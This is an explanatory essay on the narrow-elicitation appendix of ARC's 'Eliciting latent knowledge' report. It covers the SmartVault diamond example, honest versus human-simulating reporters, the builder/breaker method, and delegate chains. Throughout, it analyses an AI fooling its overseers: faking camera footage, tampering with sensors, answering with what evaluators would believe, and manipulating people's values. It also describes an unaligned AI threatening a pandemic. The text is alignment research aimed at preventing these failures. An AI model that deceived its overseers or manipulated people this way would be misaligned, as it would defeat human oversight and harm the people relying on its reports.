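# Narrow elicitation in "Eliciting latent knowledge": what it asks of an AI and whether it would be enough

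## What problem was narrow elicitation meant to solve?

Narrow elicitation is the task of getting an AI system to answer honestly when people ask it about things they already understand, in cases where anyone who knew what had happened would agree on the right answer. It covers questions like "Is the diamond still in the room?" but not "Is this a good future?" In an appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge* titled "'Narrow' elicitation and why it might be sufficient", Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) argue that honest answers to such narrow questions may be enough to deploy powerful AI safely, and that researchers should begin with them in any case.

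The three wrote for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for ways to make AI systems act as people intend. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, collaborated on the text. The forum index *Eliciting latent knowledge* dates ARC's post announcing the report to 14 December 2021. The report is named after the larger problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means training an AI to report what it knows, including facts that its overseers cannot check.

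### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues explain the problem through an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond, a camera, and many actuators that can combine in complicated ways to stop a robbery. The owner can watch the room on camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI operates them instead.

The AI chooses its actions using two learned models and a search procedure. The first model, the predictor, takes in recent camera images and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries those actions out. The second learns to imitate people's judgments of how good the forecast videos look. The search procedure goes through many candidate sequences and picks one whose forecast the second model scores well.

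The score depends on the video, and a plan can produce a reassuring video without keeping the diamond safe. It could swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond whatever happens in the room. The owner cannot catch such a plan by reading its actions, because the useful action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. A stronger search makes the problem worse because it finds more of these misleading plans.

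More cameras would help, and "Eliciting latent knowledge" supports installing them but not relying on them. A clever enough plan might defeat every sensor at once, and the paper argues that it is dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. It treats a human inspector as another sensor, since in the worst case the AI incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspection report itself.

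"Eliciting latent knowledge" starts instead from the predictor. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond after a thief has taken it, it must have allowed for what the thief did to the camera. Otherwise it would have forecast an empty pedestal. The paper says that the predictor "knows" about the tampering, meaning roughly that some feature of its computation tracks the event and helps make the forecast accurate. The owner lacks this information. According to a respondent in the forum thread *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, ARC hopes to train systems on how much people like the actions they propose. When overseers know everything the model knows, this is just reinforcement learning from human feedback, the familiar method of training on people's ratings. ELK is for cases where the model has understood something that the overseers have not.

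### Two reporters with the same record

To get at the information, Christiano and colleagues add a part to the network called the reporter. It shares the computation the predictor uses to infer what is happening, and it answers questions in ordinary language. The obvious way to train it is on easy episodes, where a weak AI runs the vault, so people can follow everything that happens and label each answer confidently. The hope is that the reporter will stay honest on episodes too hard for anyone to label.

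"Eliciting latent knowledge" tests this hope on a simplified case where the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which the probability of each depends on the variables that feed into it. The people who write the labels also reason with a Bayes net, but theirs has different variables. It might include a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack", while the predictor's might have a variable for what occupies each point in space.

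Training could then yield a direct translator, a reporter that looks up where the diamond is among the predictor's variables and converts the result into the person's terms. But training could also yield a human simulator, which takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and answers with what a person would conclude from them.

An example shows why we cannot use the labels to tell the two apart. In each case, the question is whether the diamond is still in the vault.

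| Episode | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nobody comes | The diamond on its pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| Training: a thief walks out with the diamond | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| Training: a thief props a crooked photograph before the lens and takes the diamond | An obvious photograph | No | No |
| Later: a thief feeds the camera a flawless fake and takes the diamond | The diamond on its pedestal | No | Yes |

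If every answer that disagrees with its label adds one point of loss, both reporters finish training on zero, so the loss alone does not favour the honest one. Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator. If a tired labeller takes the crooked photograph for the real thing and writes "yes", the direct translator incurs a point of loss, while a human simulator that has learned to copy such lapses incurs none. In the last row, the damage goes beyond one false answer, because the search now picks plans partly by the reporter's answers. A human simulator therefore restores the incentive to fool the camera.

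"Eliciting latent knowledge" leaves open which reporter training would produce. The paper calls it plausible at first sight that the network would naturally learn honest translation, since the predictor already understands the scene.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since proved a general version of the worry. Their counterpart to the human simulator is the "evaluation simulator", an agent that gives whatever answer its evaluator would believe. For example, an AI might learn to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the AI may have learned to predict the engineer's judgment instead of finding faults itself, and this would show only on code whose faults the engineer would miss. They prove two results about agents that perform optimally under every change in their environment. If the evaluator's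 mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every such agent is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy that is indifferent between such agents may still produce an evaluation simulator.

The second theorem establishes that a risk exists but doesn't quantify it. It also doesn't rule out strategies that inspect the model's internal workings, because such a strategy could favor one agent over another that behaves the same way. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had already pointed researchers in that direction in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the rules for a contest it ran in early 2022. ARC told entrants that better data alone would probably not solve the problem and that the training loss would probably need a term for the structure of the model. Researchers still use the original pair of terms. *Evaluation-Conditioned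 Training* (2026) begins with the same distinction and describes an attempt to exploit it by training a language model across a range of oversight quality.

### Proposal and counterexample

Christiano and colleagues reject the naive strategy because it could produce a human simulator. That possibility is enough under their method, which they describe as a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a world in which it might fail. The builder then states what a good reporter would do in that world, and the breaker looks for a bad reporter that the strategy could produce instead. If the builder can't show that the breaker's story is inconsistent, the strategy is rejected and the builder has to think of another.

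In one round, the builder suggests that a person should operate the vault, try to trick other people, and then write the labels, since the trickster knows things that an observer would miss. This defeats a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer. The breaker answers with a reporter that imitates an ideally thorough observer, who checks for every trick that any person could have thought of. This reporter does as well as the direct translator in training, but fails later when the AI exploits a physical effect that no human knows about.

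In another round, the builder penalises complexity. A human simulator has to encode a human's whole model of the world, whereas a direct translator only has to map the predictor's model onto the human's, which should be simpler. The breaker replies that the predictor's model could be so large and so different from the human's that the mapping would be more complex than the human simulator.

The breaker's worlds do not have to be likely. When a reader on the forum LessWrong questioned whether Bayes nets are a reasonable model of human thought, Cotra replied in the comments on *ARC's first technical report*, the post announcing the work, that people do not reason this way. But beings who did would be logically and physically possible, and one would not want alignment to fail in their world. ARC also has a practical reason for being this strict. It fears that a method which works on human-level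 systems could fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another, and it can test many ideas on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. The drawback is that a counterexample shows only that a failure is conceivable. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

The contest followed the same rules. An entry could win by forcing the breaker to come up with something new, even if the breaker then succeeded, so winning a prize did not mean solving ELK. The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and gave 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total.

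### A modest claim and a strong one

A method this strict needs a limit on what counts as failure. Many questions have no clear answer even for someone who knows all the facts, and if a doubtful answer to one of them were enough to reject a proposal, every proposal would fail. Christiano and colleagues therefore require the breaker to show that the model understood the question, gave an unambiguously wrong answer, and knew the right one. They call the problem "narrow" when it has this limit. They defend the limit in the appendix, where they make two claims that are easy to confuse.

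The modest claim in "Eliciting latent knowledge" is that it makes sense to start with narrow questions, whether or not AI safety eventually requires more. This is easy to accept. Nobody yet has a worst-case method for getting a straight answer about the diamond, so there is little point in faulting a method for what it would do with harder questions. The paper adds that "most readers should probably focus on that motivation".

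"Eliciting latent knowledge" makes the strong claim that there is "a good chance" that narrow elicitation is sufficient for deploying powerful AI safely. Its reasoning is that an AI that keeps people safe while they grow wiser can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves.

These claims support different decisions. The modest one gives a researcher reason to begin with the diamond, but not to persist with a method that could never go further. Someone who expected to need more might reasonably drop such a method early. Only the strong claim justifies keeping it, and "Eliciting latent knowledge" uses that claim as a further reason not to reject proposals that obviously cannot handle ambitious elicitation, which means getting honest answers also about new concepts, contested definitions or hidden influence on one's own values. In a later appendix, the report concedes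 that the approaches it explores probably could not manage ambitious elicitation, and that if safety required it, researchers might do better to look for methods that could. The report's advice that most readers rely on the modest claim therefore slightly understates what they need to accept, because its case for persisting with narrow methods rests partly on the strong one.

Christiano also made a version of the strong claim to a wider audience. In a talk abstract that Gerlach posted in the event notice *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano promised to argue that ELK would go "much of the way" towards safe deployment even if it worked only in the most straightforward cases. "Much of the way" is the more careful wording, because the report's plan combines ELK with several other unfinished techniques. The report also warns that even a perfect version could produce an AI that behaves well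 in training and catastrophically afterwards.

Because of this limit, the AI does not have to teach anyone alien concepts. In the comments under *ARC's first technical report*, Cotra gave the example of a robber who steals the diamond and hacks the camera with technology beyond human understanding. The AI must still report that the diamond is gone, because people understand that outcome, but it need not explain how the robber did it. ELK also does not require a definition of human values. Christiano told another commenter that it never tries to answer questions of the form "how good is this outcome?"; people make those judgments later, when they use the answers.

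This deliberately departs from older work on ontology identification, the problem of matching an AI's model of the world to a human's. Researchers often focused on edge cases and wanted a translation robust enough to judge actions that push the world into unfamiliar states. Christiano and colleagues considered calling their report "narrow ontology identification".

"Eliciting latent knowledge" deliberately leaves knowledge undefined. It lists features that together would strongly suggest that a model knew better, such as accurately predicting the effects of an event while denying that the event took place, and it leaves the final decision to human judgment. It argues that every approach so far fails so plainly that the definition makes no difference, and that a method whose failures were open to dispute would already be a large advance. This is a fair defence as long as the work consists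 of showing that proposals fail. A proposal that survived would be harder to assess, because the informal standard offers no way to confirm that a reporter's answers include everything the model knows.

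## Which questions must the AI answer honestly?

The person asking a narrow question must already understand it, and its right answer must be "unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening in the world", as Christiano and colleagues put it. "Is this painting better than that one?" doesn't qualify, because two people who knew all the facts could still disagree. Questions that depend on an undiscovered concept are also excluded, because nobody could ask them. "Eliciting latent knowledge" accepts that, as a result, important things may happen that people have no way to ask about.

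The second condition refers to someone who knows what happened, and the owner watching the screen may not know. So the question can be unambiguous in this sense even if the owner is completely unsure about the diamond.

The model must not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than some other answer, so it can be wrong out of ignorance without breaking the rule. Christiano and colleagues also count a failure only if the two answers are far apart. When the question asks for a quantity, the gap must be large compared with the uncertainty about that quantity and the vagueness of its definition. Slightly overstating a diamond's weight is therefore not a failure, but reporting that the diamond is present when the model knows it was stolen is one.

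"Eliciting latent knowledge" argues that unclear cases can wait because a world that is going well shouldn't contain many of them. If it is ambiguous whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong. An owner could treat an unclear answer as a reason to reject a plan, but this would also rule out some harmless plans whose results are merely unfamiliar.

### The history behind the picture

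When people see themselves alive and content in a forecast of their future, they already have an explanation in mind. The AI met their needs and kept them safe, they went on living ordinary lives, and working sensors recorded the result. Christiano and colleagues most want to know whether this familiar causal history, the chain of events leading to the observation, is the true one.

"Eliciting latent knowledge" gives examples of false histories that break the chain between the people and the screen at different points. The data on the screen may come from somewhere other than the camera. The camera's light detectors may fail. The camera may work but point at a moving picture of a person, or film machines built to look human. It may film real people who are actors, trained to look happy. Or the original people may still be there, with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. In that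 last case every sensor works, so checking the equipment would not reveal the problem.

In all these cases, somebody has to do extra work to make the scene look normal. A screen in front of the camera could show almost anything, and it shows people going about their business only because someone made the effort to produce that picture. Neurons under outside control could likewise produce a much wider range of behaviour than the person ever would, so if the behaviour still looks ordinary, whoever controls the neurons must be imitating the person.

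The AI doesn't have to describe any of this work. Suppose someone kidnaps a man and leaves a double in his place, and an overseer asks why the figure on camera looks like the man who was there yesterday. The AI must not reply that he is the same man and that people change little in a day. But it doesn't have to mention the kidnapping or explain the double, which might involve technology that nobody understands. Christiano and colleagues would even accept "it just happened by chance".

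Accepting "chance" as an answer is surprising in a project about honesty, because an AI that knows about the kidnapping also knows a better answer and so fails a strict reading of the comparative rule. But "Eliciting latent knowledge" counts only failures that matter. To defeat a proposal, a critic must show that the model hid something important. "Chance" hides the kidnapper, but the overseer still learns from it that the normal explanation is false, which is enough to reject the plan.

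### Border cases

Although borderline questions cannot defeat a proposal, Christiano and colleagues work through several to show what they have in mind.

In one example, Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and Bob says "7". Unknown to anyone, tiny machines in his brain caused that answer by altering the electrical field in a neuron. The AI may still attribute the answer to randomness, because Alice expected no further explanation and understands the chemistry of neurons no better than that of tiny machines. In another case, she asks for the capital of France. Bob says "Paris" because a machine in a hollowed-out part of his brain computed the answer and manipulated his neurons so that he said it. The AI would be unambiguously wrong to say that he learned the answer in school. This time Alice has an explanation in mind, which is that Bob knows the capital and is inclined to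 answer honestly. That explanation refers to a real mechanism in his brain, even if she has no idea how the mechanism works.

A person can therefore ask about a mechanism without being able to describe it. The two conversations also show a gap in the test. The AI has to report the machines only where they replace a cause that Alice had in mind, as they do in one conversation, while similar machines count as noise in the other. A plan that influenced people solely through choices they regard as random would pass the test. "Eliciting latent knowledge" proposes a separate defence against that kind of manipulation.

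The next case is an AI that divides up the world differently from people. It might represent everything as constantly changing physical fields, with no lasting objects. If someone asks whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago, the AI should still say "yes", because the chair's persistence explains to a person why it looks the same at 7:06 as at 7:05. If someone swapped the chair for an identical one at 7:05, or replaced it one tiny piece at a time during that minute, the AI must not say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

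Replacing an object piece by piece raises the ship of Theseus puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank. Christiano and colleagues don't try to solve it. The ship keeps its appearance because people choose new parts that resemble the old ones, and a person can understand that reason whatever they decide about the ship's identity. The AI has to get that reason right, which lets it avoid much of the metaphysics, but it still has to judge which reasons people would regard as ordinary.

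The overseers' concept may itself be mistaken, as when they blame flu on "miasma", or bad air, and the AI knows that viruses cause it. "Eliciting latent knowledge" would never accept a case about miasma as a convincing counterexample, because the concept is too thin to support unambiguous statements. It still offers a view of how the AI should answer. If ten guests fall ill after a party, and miasma is the overseers' only explanation for such clusters, the AI should say that miasma was present, because the word refers, however badly, to something real that produces the clusters. If a bioterrorist poisons everybody on the guest list, the AI should say that there was no miasma, even though the overseers would infer that there was.

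So a question that rests on a false theory can still be meaningful, but the boundaries of the right answer get fuzzier as the theory gets worse. How many questions this affects depends on how many of our own concepts would seem as mistaken as miasma to an AI that understood the world far better than we do. "In the room" probably isn't one of them, but "healthy" and "acting freely" are harder to be sure of.

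The last example is a strawberry that an AI has made from scratch. Nobody has settled which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, so Christiano and colleagues ask where it came from instead of requiring a correct answer to "Is that really a strawberry?" An ordinary strawberry grew on a plant, which grew from a seed, which came from an earlier plant. "Strawberry plant" can be just as vague, since the AI could have built a plant with the right DNA, but the same question can be asked about each earlier plant until the answer reaches one that was alive before the AI had done anything strange, which is clearly a strawberry plant. The manufactured strawberry has no such ancestry. The best explanation of it in human terms might be that its atoms came together at random, or that something happened which people cannot understand.

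Some other apparently narrow approaches instead teach an AI to classify patterns of atoms. A classifier has to judge every pattern, including ones that no person has ever considered, whereas the historical question needs only a secure starting point and familiar steps from there. But the test cannot approve anything new in kind, however good it is, which is a heavy restriction on manufactured goods. The restriction matters less for the use that "Eliciting latent knowledge" proposes, which is to check that people are still thinking for themselves and that their later opinions grew out of their earlier ones in the usual way.

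### The dispute over "unambiguous"

Several readers doubted that ARC could rely so heavily on the word "unambiguous". In the comments under *ARC's first technical report*, Ramana Kumar distinguished two problems. In one, the person labelling the data has missed something but would understand it if they saw it. In the other, the state of the world is so strange that people would need further thought and understanding to decide what the right label was. Kumar asked which of these ARC meant to solve.

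Cotra replied that it was the first, and counted the robbery with incomprehensible technology as part of it. Xu included some of the second as well, and thought the AI should answer questions about the diamond "no matter how alien the world gets". The right answer is roughly the one a person would give if the sensors were working as intended, and Xu didn't think finding it required long deliberation. Xu wanted these answers because the world might become strange faster than people can come to understand it. Clear answers to narrow questions would let people reward AI systems for keeping people's immediate surroundings understandable while they think.

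Christiano agreed with both but objected to sorting whole states of the world into those that people understand and those they don't. In his view, ambiguity belongs to a particular property in a particular state. If one room is normal and the room next door is bizarre, questions about the normal room are still easy. He thought most strange states can be translated into human terms, with the untranslatable parts appearing as noise, "perhaps very surprising noise".

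These replies address Kumar's first worry, because a world can be largely incomprehensible and still contain plain facts about a diamond. But Xu's version goes further than the appendix needs. Xu suggested that every state settles whether a diamond is present, and treated this as something like an empirical claim about diamonds. The strawberry example shows how that claim could fail. If an AI took the diamond apart and rebuilt it molecule by molecule, people might know every detail and still disagree about whether the original diamond was there.

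Kumar's second, more basic doubt was about a distinction Xu had drawn. Xu had said that there was no ambiguity about whether a state contained a diamond, only potentially about whether a person could detect it from any set of observations. Kumar thought these were the same ambiguity. If tiny robots filter what someone sees, that person could perhaps disable the robots and look again. If no possible observation would settle whether the diamond is there, Kumar asked, in what sense is there a definite fact about it? Kumar allowed that the answer might depend on which observations count as possible, since every observation also intervenes in the world and some interventions may be out of reach.

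Christiano answered that examples are easy to construct. In a simple imagined universe, outsiders could know exactly which features give rise to the inhabitants' beliefs about diamonds. The outsiders could then say whether those features are present, even if the inhabitants could never find out, whatever they did.

Christiano and colleagues give the example of a universe that runs on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Its inhabitants see only the total number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and from changes in these totals they infer objects, such as one of size five that moves diagonally. The predictor reasons about the cells themselves. To find the probability that a given object is at a given place and time, the direct translator takes every history of the grid that fits the observations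 and adds up the probabilities of those in which the matching pattern of cells appears there. The inhabitants' question thus has a definite meaning in terms of cells they cannot see. This answers Kumar on the point of logic, because a fact can be definite and still be hidden from the people who ask about it. It doesn't establish that words like "safe" correspond to anything as crisp as a pattern of cells.

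Charlie Steiner worried about assuming that people are competent at every judgment of interest until something goes wrong, though Steiner had no objection to picking out judgments that people are basically competent to make and eliciting the knowledge relevant to them. Whether something is "the same diamond", for example, depends partly on how people think about diamonds, and the details of their thinking will start to matter if an AI is searching hard for cases where those details affect the answer.

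ARC had no precise definition of "no ambiguity". Christiano defended this to Kumar on the same grounds as leaving "knowledge" undefined, but granted that precise definitions might help solve the problem.

However, Steiner's objection does apply later, when a planner searches for a high score. A breaker looking for counterexamples can choose to avoid borderline cases, but the planner has no reason to, and it may well end up in them because that is where human judgments are easiest to exploit. Asking why the chair looks the same, instead of whether it is the same chair, relies less on human concepts, but it introduces some reliance on the idea of a normal explanation, which is also a human concept.

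Alignment researchers also debated whether narrow questions need a "true" boundary between yes and no. This boundary would exist for every conceivable case only if someone had already extended our intuitions about diamonds to all of them, which is most of the difficulty. But without such a boundary, it is unclear what a guarantee of safety would mean. One participant suggested a boundary that covers only some cases, so that the reporter could answer "ambiguous" about a diamond that someone had disassembled and rebuilt. This fits well with treating unclear answers as warnings. However, the reporter would have to identify the easy cases, and the participant conceded that there might be no test for which cases are ambiguous.

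### A predictor that loses track of the diamond

An answer can be false even if every question is clear and the reporter translates perfectly. Four alignment researchers showed how this could happen with a thought experiment about a predictor that reduces its own computation.

A plan might permanently and undetectably tamper with every sensor, so that from then on they show whatever they would have shown if the vault had done nothing. A thief may or may not take the diamond afterwards. The predictor no longer needs to track this to forecast the camera's output, because only the diamond in the false footage affects what the camera will show, and that diamond behaves exactly as the real one would have in an undisturbed vault. A predictor that keeps only what it needs could therefore drop the real diamond and use its single "diamond" variable for the one in the footage. A direct translator asked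 whether the diamond is in the vault would look up that variable and answer "yes", whether or not a thief had taken the real diamond.

The four didn't argue that such a predictor is likely. It is accurate and efficient, so training could produce it, and ARC's worst-case rules require only that possibility.

A commenter on *ARC's first technical report* had pointed out a difficulty in constructing such a thought experiment. In the real world, something might interrupt the false footage and reveal that the diamond is missing. A predictor that had stopped tracking the real diamond would then forecast badly, so it can stop tracking the diamond without losing accuracy only if the deception is certain to last. The thought experiment avoids this problem by assuming that the deception lasts.

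An obvious repair is to ask whether anyone has tampered with the sensors. The predictor must have registered the tampering, since that is what allowed it to stop tracking the diamond. "Eliciting latent knowledge" then considers a different plan, in which the vault's AI builds a second AI that is cleverer than the predictor. The predictor cannot foresee what the second AI will do, only that the camera will go on showing a diamond, much as a club chess player facing Magnus Carlsen can foresee losing without foreseeing the moves. The predictor may therefore skip everything that happens after the second AI starts work and never represent the tampering. The question about sensors could then get a reassuring answer too, and the overseer would have to ask whether the plan builds an AI capable of tampering.

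Each repair depends on someone thinking of the right further question. "Eliciting latent knowledge" takes this as a sign that there might be many more such cases, though it gives only these two and says that neither makes the problem impossible.

The causal-history test may cope better than the example suggests. When the question is whether the diamond is in the vault, the translator consults a variable whose meaning has changed. To answer whether the camera will show a diamond because an undisturbed diamond is in front of it, the translator would need the predictor's grounds for its forecast. Those grounds are the tampering in the first plan and the new AI's abilities in the second. Neither is the normal cause, so one general question might replace both repairs. Whether anyone can extract a predictor's grounds in this way is a separate technical problem.

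A commenter replied to the four that ELK was only ever meant to rule out answers the model knows to be worse, and this predictor doesn't know where the diamond is. More importantly, the commenter argued, an AI cannot exploit a fact it doesn't know, so it could not use the missing diamond in a plot against its owners.

The reply works if one system holds all the knowledge. But the thought experiment separates the planner, which chooses the actions, from the predictor. The planner might know why it chose a sequence of actions when the predictor does not. The commenter compared this to plagiarism, which is easy to commit but hard to detect from the finished essay. The commenter considered a fully separate planner clearly unsafe in the worst case, and instead pictured one large network with three small parts attached, for predicting, planning and reporting. Nearly all the relevant knowledge would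 be in the shared network, where the reporter could access it. Designers could also feed the planner's internal activity directly into the reporter.

One of the four accepted this, described their result as showing that ELK is hard when the reporter has no access to the planner, and added that the original report never says such access is necessary. This concession narrows their argument considerably, but some of the danger remains even if the planner knows nothing. The SmartVault's planner could be a blind search through sequences of actions that keeps whichever ones get a "yes". Plans that fake the footage would get a "yes" every time, while plans that actually try to stop a thief would sometimes fail. The search could therefore settle on plans that fake the footage without any part of the system knowing that the diamond was at risk.

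## How could narrow answers be enough to guide a powerful AI?

An owner who can trust the answer to "Is the diamond still there?" can reject any plan that loses the diamond. Steering a powerful AI in the wider world seems to take more, because people also care about things that no narrow question covers, such as which of two distant futures is better. Christiano and colleagues think honest narrow answers may be enough even so. Their argument has three premises:

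1. If people can get honest answers to narrow questions, they can have an AI keep them safe and give them room to grow wiser.
2. They can leave the hard questions about what they want to their wiser future selves.
3. In a future that is going well, it is never unclear whether people are alive and well, so the AI does not have to settle borderline cases.

The argument depends most on the premise that hard questions can be left for later. Future people will have to answer every question the AI cannot, so the outcome depends on how well they judge. If they are alive, fed and cheerful but their judgment has gone wrong, every narrow answer will be reassuring and the AI will carry out a bad decision. The premise also assumes that people can wait without a less patient rival taking control first.

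### A chain of delegates

Narrow elicitation rules out the obvious way to use an honest AI, which is to ask it how good the consequences of each action would be. Judging the far future might require facts that nobody could explain to us and concepts that nobody has yet. Christiano and colleagues give the example of deciding whether an alien form of life matters morally.

"Eliciting latent knowledge" proposes asking about the next 24 hours. With narrow questions, a person can check whether tomorrow's version of themselves has eaten, is unhurt, and really is the person they appear to be. The AI is considering many actions, each leading to a different possible tomorrow with people who could take over the judging. The person picks a favourite among these people as their delegate, called H1. H1 will usually be the same person a day later, because people trust those who resemble them, but it could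 be someone wiser, or someone else if the person is about to die. H1 then picks H2 from the same set of possible tomorrows, H2 picks H3, and so on for a long time. The AI chooses today's action by predicting how much the last delegate would like it. Since nobody today can question H1, every step after the first relies on the AI's predictions of what the delegates would say.

In an invented example with two steps, Ana owns a field, and on Monday evening her AI can either sell it or keep it. She doesn't know which is better, so she compares the Tuesdays that would follow. If the AI keeps the field, a quarrel with a neighbour makes her miss lunch and lose most of a night's sleep. If the AI sells it, she eats and sleeps as usual, and the AI confirms that she looks rested because she slept and that nobody has drugged her. She picks the Tuesday Ana who has sold the field, whom we call H1. The AI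 predicts that H1 would rather hand the decision to a Wednesday Ana who has spent the day reading a surveyor's report, whom we call H2, than to one who has spent it ill in bed. If the chain stops there, the AI predicts what H2 thinks of Monday's options. H2 has learned that the village's only spring is in the field and wishes she still owned it, so on Monday the AI keeps the field.

Monday's Ana judged only meals and sleep, yet the decision depended on a spring she knew nothing about. The AI also took its verdict from someone living in a future that the AI then avoided. Christiano and colleagues want this separation between the person who judges a world and the people who live in it. Otherwise the AI could get a good verdict by manipulating the inhabitants to be easily pleased, which may be much easier than earning money for them in a competitive economy. In a fuller version, each delegate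 would also say how much they like what is happening in the world, so that views about people and views about outcomes develop together.

### The older version and Dai's questions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "indirect normativity" for this general approach, which defines an AI's goal by what people would conclude after further reflection, instead of stating the goal outright. Christiano had already tried to make the approach exact in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). Christiano did not think the result solved the problem of controlling AI, but knew of no earlier precise goal that an AI could pursue without restrictions and without obviously terrible consequences.

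In the comments under *ARC's first technical report*, Wei Dai asked why the old version needed replacing. Christiano replied that it defined the goal as the output of a program that would have to run for an extremely long time, and an AI might be able to acquire power without being able to reason about anything so abstract. The old version also relied on hypothetical people whose circumstances were unlike any real person's and who might reach different or worse conclusions. The new version relies on easy predictions about people living in the real world under their AI's protection, and on predictions about the future that any power-seeking AI would need to make anyway.

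Dai doubted that the predictions would stay easy. A chain of delegates might lead to someone in a world that the AI considers very unlikely. An AI can seek power without understanding such worlds, because it only needs to predict the likely ones. Christiano replied that the delegates should be very similar to people who will actually exist, and ideally indistinguishable from them. This makes the predictions more manageable but limits whom people can choose. They would have to pass over the wisest available delegate if that person were the product of an unlikely history.

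Dai also asked how the AI would get the last delegate's opinion about today, since that person would be absorbed in their own life. If the AI copied them into a simulation to ask, the copy would know something odd was going on. Christiano's preferred answer is that nobody should have to evaluate a distant world. Each delegate says only what they want next, and the AI tries to provide it. If the AI cannot, because it failed to gather the necessary resources years earlier, it considers a different action for today.

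Christiano admitted that the strong form of this answer probably fails. Delegates may grow wiser and realise that something in their past was bad, as Ana does on Wednesday. They may then keep quiet, because reporting it would lead the AI to choose a history in which they never exist. A delegate who tries to work out which future is their own, and favours it, would also remove the AI's reason to gather resources. Christiano could not see how to restore that reason without giving up the separation that protects against manipulation.

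### What the scheme takes for granted

Christiano and colleagues list four assumptions. First, it must be fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while an AI pursues complicated plans for them. Second, people must accept a future in which AI systems look after basic needs, by current moral standards, and otherwise mostly wait for instructions. Third, the AI must be able to reason about what people want and will say, at about the level of difficulty of "Eliciting latent knowledge" itself. Fourth, the people must be basically reasonable and able to follow such reasoning.

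The assumptions about safety and waiting have a precedent in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano, 2019). The post supposes that for any strategy an unaligned AI might use to influence the distant future, a group of people of similar size would have an analogous strategy that wins a similar amount of "flexible influence", meaning resources that are useful whatever one later decides to do with them. If that is true, people lose little by waiting, because they can gather influence first and work out their aims afterwards.

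Dai objected in the discussion there that an AI which respects its user's wishes will also respect the user's mistakes, and so fall behind an AI without that restraint, especially if the best strategies are too subtle for people to follow. Christiano answered that the wish is something like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", rather than a specific order such as to start a car company. This helps with bad orders, but some strategies are impossible to copy for other reasons. An AI that needs neither food nor air can threaten people with a pandemic, and they cannot make the same threat in return. People would learn from honest answers about the future that they were losing such a contest, but this wouldn't help them win it.

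Apart from these assumptions, Christiano and colleagues admit several gaps.

| Gap | How it arises | Their response |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | An action leads to many possible tomorrows, so people must choose between probability distributions over delegates | A random member of one group could rate the next; combining the ratings is difficult but, they believe, possible |
| Counterfactual questions | The AI must predict what someone would say next week if it took one action now and another later | They are unsure it can, but any long-range planner must consider such cases at least implicitly |
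| Regret | A delegate finds that the AI has no way to feed them tonight and wishes it had acted differently earlier | The AI should use this information, but doing so complicates the defence against manipulation |
| Accumulated error | Each person may choose a slightly worse successor | People already take this risk in ordinary life |

The last gap could be large. If, hypothetically, each daily handover had a one-in-a-thousand chance of going irreversibly wrong, only about 2.6% of ten-year chains would avoid such a failure. Christiano and colleagues reply that everyone already depends on such a chain, because what people do today affects who they will be tomorrow. They see no better hope of reaching good conclusions, and people who prefer to change slowly and cautiously could still do so.

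The comparison with ordinary life is fair for random mistakes. But people don't ordinarily search through thousands of possible versions of tomorrow for the one that looks best, and such a search tends to find versions whose faults are hard to see. Christiano and colleagues recognise a form of this problem in a footnote, where they suggest choosing a spread of delegates if the single favourite is unusually likely to be a bad choice.

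"Eliciting latent knowledge" treats predicting people far in the future as less of a problem. The AI only needs to know that those people will want to be alive and to have influence, not what else they will want. An unaligned AI faces much the same long chain of reasoning, because it has to think about passing resources to later copies of itself, which pass them on in turn. If no AI can plan that far ahead, an aligned AI doesn't need to.

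### Manipulation that looks normal

A person looking at who they will be tomorrow can see that nobody has shot or starved them, but they may not be able to see that a clever talker has led them to a view they would never have endorsed, or that a virus with no early symptoms has begun to change their values over decades. Narrow ELK does not flag such cases, because it lets the AI attribute to chance anything that people do not understand.

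Christiano and colleagues rely on the fact that manipulation is rare unless somebody aims for it, rather than turning to ambitious elicitation. They imagine a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible to exist and picks a ten-second advertisement for one viewer. Five years later, after much thought, the viewer devotes their life to making paperclips. Nothing in those five years looks wrong, and the viewer ultimately concludes that paperclips are wonderful.

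Before seeing the advertisement, however, the viewer had no strong preference about which of many advertisements to watch. The remedy is to average the verdicts of all the future selves who looked equally good beforehand. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 possible advertisements and that one of them converts the viewer. The converted self gives a world of paperclips 100 points and an ordinary good world 0, while each of the other 999 selves gives paperclips 0 and the ordinary world 60. An AI that consulted only the converted self would favor paperclips, but averaging all 1,000 selves gives paperclips 0.1 points and the ordinary world 59.94. This method doesn't require anyone to know how the advertisement works, or even that it manipulated the viewer.

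The remedy depends on someone choosing the group of selves in advance, because the viewer would defend the advertisement if asked five years later. The same failure can return if the future is so strange that today's person can judge it only by whether its inhabitants say they are content, since manipulated people may say so too. Judging the future in short steps is meant to prevent this. Someone in 2028 first judges whether 2029 looks right, and then someone in 2029 judges 2030.

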